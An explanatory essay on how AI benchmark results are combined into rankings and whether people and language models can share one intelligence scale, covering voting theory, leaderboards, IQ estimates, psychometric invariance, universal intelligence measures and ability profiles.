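Every method of combining tasks becomes less stable when the tasks rank the models differently. Zhang and Hardt studied 18 benchmarks, some using average scores and others win rates. They found that the more the tasks' rankings differed, the more the overall ranking could shift after changes that should not matter. A benchmark made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable, but it would provide no more information than the original task.

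### When the data escape the theorem

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real results may never include the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns that rule out circles under majority comparison. The first two do so only when the number of measures is odd.

In the first pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model top and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, one such order is a newer version of GPT-4, an older version, then GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. The older GPT-4 beat each of the others on two of the three measures. When the measures are ordered by where their top models fall on the line, the middle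 measure's top model always beats every other model on a majority of measures. Any model to its right loses to it on the middle measure and on every measure whose top model is further left, and together these are a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its left.

In the second pattern, every set of three or more models contains a group that each measure ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. In the third, any two measures order at most one pair of models differently.

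Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on all 57 MMLU subjects. Majority comparison gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random orders. At least one of the three patterns held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations. But four of the six available measures were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy, so some of this agreement was almost guaranteed. With one measure of accuracy, plus speed and length, 80.84% of rankings were consistent.

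When there is no consistent ranking, one suggestion is to look for a model that beats every other one. If none does, a buyer can take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from this shortlist according to what matters most for the job. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

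### Several rankings instead of one

Another option is to publish several rankings for different groups of users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) studied votes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. The data covered 52 models and 116 languages, with about 89,000 votes for a winner and 19,000 ties. Arena's statistical model gives each language model a score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the chance that one model will beat the other.

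Rankings differed greatly between languages. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but last in votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Moondra and colleagues fitted 388 further rankings to groups of votes defined by language, task or both, then looked for a small set that covered as many votes as possible. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the winner a chance of winning that met a chosen threshold. At the same threshold, the overall ranking covered 21% of votes and a set of five covered more than 96%.

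This comparison greatly favours the set, because each vote can count towards whichever ranking fits it. Suppose one ranking has very large gaps between the models and a second is its exact reverse. Whichever model wins a vote, one of the two rankings will have given that result a high probability, so the pair would cover every vote even if people had voted at random. Some of the group rankings may also fit chance patterns in the data, since a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking of up to 52 models.

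The evidence that language matters is stronger than the 96% figure suggests, because rankings for particular languages separated the models much more sharply than rankings from random groups of votes did. A fairer test would choose the ranking by the prompt's language, before looking at the vote, and then predict votes that were not used to fit that ranking.

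## Can people, language models and other systems share one scale of intelligence?

A person's IQ is a rank among other people. Psychologists give an IQ test to a large sample of the population, then convert the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of people. A language model can take the same test and have its score converted the same way, but the result may not describe the same ability.

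### Language models with IQ scores

In May 2026, VentureBeat described AI IQ, a website by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea that estimates the IQs of more than 50 language models. The estimates come from 12 benchmarks rather than an IQ test. The site groups the benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts each result into an IQ with a hand-calibrated curve, and averages the scores for the four groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with about 132. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, got about 75.

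Among people, an IQ of 136 is higher than 99% of the population and an IQ of 75 is lower than about 95%. A score of 75 is an odd description of GPT-4 Turbo, which could answer questions on far more subjects than almost anyone. The curves determine how the models compare with people, and the site doesn't publish the exact formulas. If every curve were 20 points higher, the models would stay in the same order, but GPT-4 Turbo would be close to the human average.

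A rival site, TrackingAI, gives models an actual IQ test from Mensa Norway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 on it, compared with about 131 on AI IQ. About one person in 50 reaches 131, and one in 320 reaches 141. Mensa's test consists only of abstract patterns, so the two sites measure different things. AI IQ may still be a convenient way to compare models only with one another.

### When the same score means something else

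Comparing people's scores with models' scores requires measurement invariance, which Epoch AI's index also assumes when comparing models with one another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that psychologists check for it thoroughly before they use a test designed for one human group on another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares skipping this check to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean what it means for a person.

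In a simple statistical model, a person's score on item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here ξ is the latent trait, such as reasoning ability, and αᵢ is the score of someone whose trait is zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises per unit of the trait, and εᵢ is everything else, including luck. Invariance requires that people with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If α is 10 and λ is 2 in one group, while α is 20 and λ is 0.5 in another, then ignoring ε, a score of 30 corresponds to a trait of 10 in the first group and 20 in the second.

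Practice alone can change what a test measures. *Nonhuman Intelligence*, a blog post, describes a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad of students who took a medical school admission test twice. Their first scores correlated with intelligence but not with memory. Their retest scores correlated less with intelligence and much more with memory. Only the first scores predicted the students' grades over three years. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may be more like the students on their second attempt.

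A human-looking result doesn't prove invariance either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers do. If a model gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the scoring rule reverses the second answer to 2, and the model averages 3 for sociability. Human averages on such questionnaires are often close to 3, so the model looks like an ordinary person even though it gave the same answer to opposite statements.

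### Fitting a human test to Claude

The blog *Nonhuman Intelligence* tried to check invariance for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. The test had 26 matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a grid. A statistical model with one general factor fitted people's answers very well. Claude took the test 50 times, with the puzzles described in words, and the plan was to fit the same statistical model to its results.

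This turned out to be impossible, because Claude gave almost the same answers in all 50 runs. The runs were more like one person taking the test 50 times than like 50 different people taking it once. A loading describes how scores rise and fall together, so it can't be estimated from scores that hardly vary.

The blogger then compared which puzzles were difficult for people and for Claude. Groups of people with different amounts of training tended to get the same puzzles right, but Claude's successes were practically unrelated to theirs. The written format doesn't seem to be the reason, because when 36 people solved the puzzles from written descriptions, their results resembled those of other people and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's. With only 26 puzzles, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.32, which still rules out a close match. These results come from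 a single 2024 model, so they don't show how newer models would do.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that factor analysis relies on real differences between individuals, and giving the puzzles to hundreds of different models would provide that missing variation. But Sühr and colleagues ask what would count as a representative sample of models. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them versions of a few originals, so the estimated loadings would depend on which versions the researcher included.

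Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so an improvement in law can raise a model's average score almost six times as much as the same improvement in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that extra training in law has raised the model's general intelligence.

Comparing people with animals is also difficult. *Nonhuman Intelligence* reports that a model of human abilities fits apes' scores on one set of tests reasonably well, but adult humans would get everything right on those tests. So researchers would have to compare the apes with preschool children, whose abilities may be organised differently from those of adults.

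### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. To turn this into one number, someone would have to list the goals and environments and decide how much each counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no correct way to do either, a problem that better tests would not solve. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

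Vision is hard to place on a shared scale of intelligence. Recognising the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but we have no basis for deciding how much it should count compared with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of what human brains do.

People seem generally intelligent partly because the tests consist of things people do. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of π in our heads, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think judging a language model by its performance in a desert without electricity is as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our echolocation.

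They call an intelligence familiar if it works or behaves like ours, and strange if it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect AI to be stranger than either, with superhuman performance in some areas, subhuman in others, and occasional mistakes that few people would make. Such a mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model can do much else.

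The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives a typical example. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer programs and write in dozens of languages, but when asked for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. A reader replied that a newer model had just succeeded at the same task. Such failures can disappear quickly, so they are poor evidence of what AI will never do, but a system that overcomes one can still have others.

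Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing about people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills are only weakly related, but people's scores on different mental tests correlate at nearly 0.5 on average. Their argument about weights doesn't depend on his view.

### Is a rough scale good enough?

An arbitrary choice of weights matters little if every reasonable choice gives nearly the same ranking of systems. When abilities are strongly correlated, as they are among language models, a system that does well under one set of weights will usually do well under another. Similarly, an Olympic athlete is clearly fitter than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs, even though there is no correct way to weigh running against swimming.

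This is a good defence of ranking people with people and models with models. It is a weaker defence of ranking them together, because a correlation within each group may not hold across both. Suppose two people and two models take a test of general knowledge and a test of what happened to them last week:

| | General knowledge | Last week's events |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 20 | 70 |
| Second person | 30 | 80 |
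| First model | 80 | 20 |
| Second model | 90 | 30 |

Within each pair, whoever does better on one test also does better on the other, but across all four, the correlation between the two tests' scores is about −0.93. Sühr and colleagues similarly warn that a model that outperforms people on one task may not do so on another, since even rankings of models are stable only when the models have trained on the same data.

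Another reply is that the period when AI is better than people at some things and worse at others may be short. One reader of the forum post expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line on a graph would describe the overall change well, even if it hid much of the detail in the middle. The post's author disagreed that the line would then be a good description. The reply depends on a forecast, and it works only for comparisons where one side is far ahead.

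Some arguments about AI progress don't need a single scale. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The argument mainly uses one of those activities, designing machines. We can restate it in terms of separate abilities. A system good enough at the skills used in AI research could improve those skills and then others, even if it were bad at counting words. This version is slightly weaker, because progress could stall if research needed one ability that the system lacked. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define "recursive AI", which could do all AI research without people, separately from human-level AI, and say that such types of AI could arrive before or after human-level AI.

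### Testing a system in every possible environment

Instead of choosing tasks, a universal measure could include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- **The agent, π,** is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
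- **An environment, μ,** is a game or situation that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- **The set E** contains every environment whose rules a computer could work out, provided that the total reward can't exceed 1.
- **The value V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
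- **The complexity K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to an idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- **The weight 2^−K(μ)** halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most. The weights also keep the infinite sum finite.

The weights favour agents that notice simple patterns in many situations. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it could only play chess.

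The order can depend on the reference machine, however. Here is an invented example with three environments and two agents:

| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Simple learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 3 | 12 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Biased coins | 5 | 14 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On machine 1, the simple learner scores 0.6/8 + 0.5/32 ≈ 0.091 and the chess computer scores 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001. On machine 2, where the instructions for chess are very short, the chess computer scores 0.25 and the simple learner scores about 0.0002.

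One reference machine can run any program written for another by using a translator program, so complexities on the two machines can differ only by a limited number of bits. The choice of machine is therefore unimportant when programs are millions of bits long, but nine extra bits divide an environment's weight by 512. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change how agents rank, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

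Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score almost without limit. For any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as we like to the highest possible. That machine gives enormous weight to an environment that rewards an agent normally as long as it acts as the chosen agent would, and never rewards it again once it does anything else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest score on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

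Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translator to some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard. So even if a measure includes every environment, we still choose their weights when we choose the reference machine.

The measure is also hard to use in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and tries to estimate the score instead. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

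### Skill gained from experience

A chess program can play brilliantly because its developers built in their knowledge of chess or let it practise millions of times. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that its skill therefore says little about its intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In simplified notation, his measure is

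the average over tasks of ω × θ × expected value of GD/(P + E).

- **ω and θ** are the value of the task and the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- **GD, the generalisation difficulty,** is how much of the solution the system can't get from what it started with and the simplest program that would have handled its training perfectly.
- **P, the priors,** is how much of the solution was already in the system at the start.
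- **E, the experience,** is how much new and relevant information the system received in training.

GD, P and E are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The expected value counts only the courses of training in which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 for both. One starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other starts with priors of 0.4 and needs experience of 0.6, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent by this measure, although both are equally skilled.

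To use the formula, an examiner would need to know what the system started with and everything relevant it learned afterwards. Developers rarely disclose that much about a language model's training data. A person's priors include whatever evolution has built into the brain, which psychologists are still trying to establish. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, there is also no general method for finding the shortest programs.

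The measure would also give a very low score to a system that could do every task from the start, because it would have nothing left to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

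Chollet also rejects a universal scale. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one, which suggests that our abilities suit particular problems. He agrees that the value of a set of tasks is subjective. He proposes choosing human tasks openly and comparing people and machines only on tasks that require the same prior knowledge. His benchmark, ARC, uses puzzles with coloured grids that are meant to need only basic notions of objects, goals, numbers and geometry. Within the limits of those puzzles, it compares how people and machines learn more fairly.

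### Ability profiles

A profile reports several abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues based theirs on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

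| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

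The total depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get 9 points for speed and none for storing memories, although a system that can't retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32 instead of 57. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, it would score 0, because it gets no points for storing memories.

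Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets their definition of AGI as requiring a system to match people in every ability. On that interpretation, GPT-5 would not have met the definition under any weighting.

The profile is also less suited to showing where AI is ahead of people. A model that knows far more than any well-educated adult still gets at most 10 points for general knowledge, so its score doesn't show how far ahead it is. The ten categories also come from differences between people, so they may not be the best way to describe differences between models.

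In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduce 18 scales for rating what a task demands. The scales cover five areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and how unusual or long a task is. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI systems. Each scale has levels from 0 to 5 and above. A story about someone with a false belief may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

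Task length has its own scale because a long task can be hard without requiring much ability. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then estimated the abilities of 15 models from how often they succeeded at each level of demand. Each model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the usual results of factor analysis or item response theory. In their illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would have led to the wrong prediction, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

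Levels of knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Predictions based on the demand scales were also better than those of the other methods tested, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that profiles contain useful information that a single score leaves out. But the 15 test-takers were all language models, so the results don't show that level 3 means the same for a person as for a model.

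### Ordering systems without weights

Some profiles can be ranked without any weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Suppose three systems have these scores:

| System | Writing | Mathematics | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Old model | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Person | 60 | 40 | 95 |

The new model dominates the old one. Neither model dominates the person, who remembers last week better than both but is worse at writing and mathematics. Mathematicians call dominance a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others incomparable, such as the two quiz players who were each better at one subject.

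GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability in the ten-ability profile, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. In Shea's charts, GPT-5.5 had a higher IQ than Claude Opus 4.7 but a lower score for emotional intelligence, so which model ranks higher depends on how the two scores are weighted.

Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two systems would be better than the other at all three of three abilities a quarter of the time, but at all ten of ten only once in 512 times. Dominance is much more common when abilities are positively correlated. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that gives reward forever after the first agent's choice and never after the second's, and another that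 does the reverse.

If points on the different tests are comparable, even rough agreement about weights can be enough to rank more pairs. Suppose writing and mathematics in the table count equally. The person then ranks above the old model if memory's share of the total weight is more than about 11%, and above the new model if that share is more than about 32%. People who choose different weights for memory, all between 15% and 25%, would therefore agree on the order: the new model first, the person second and the old model third.
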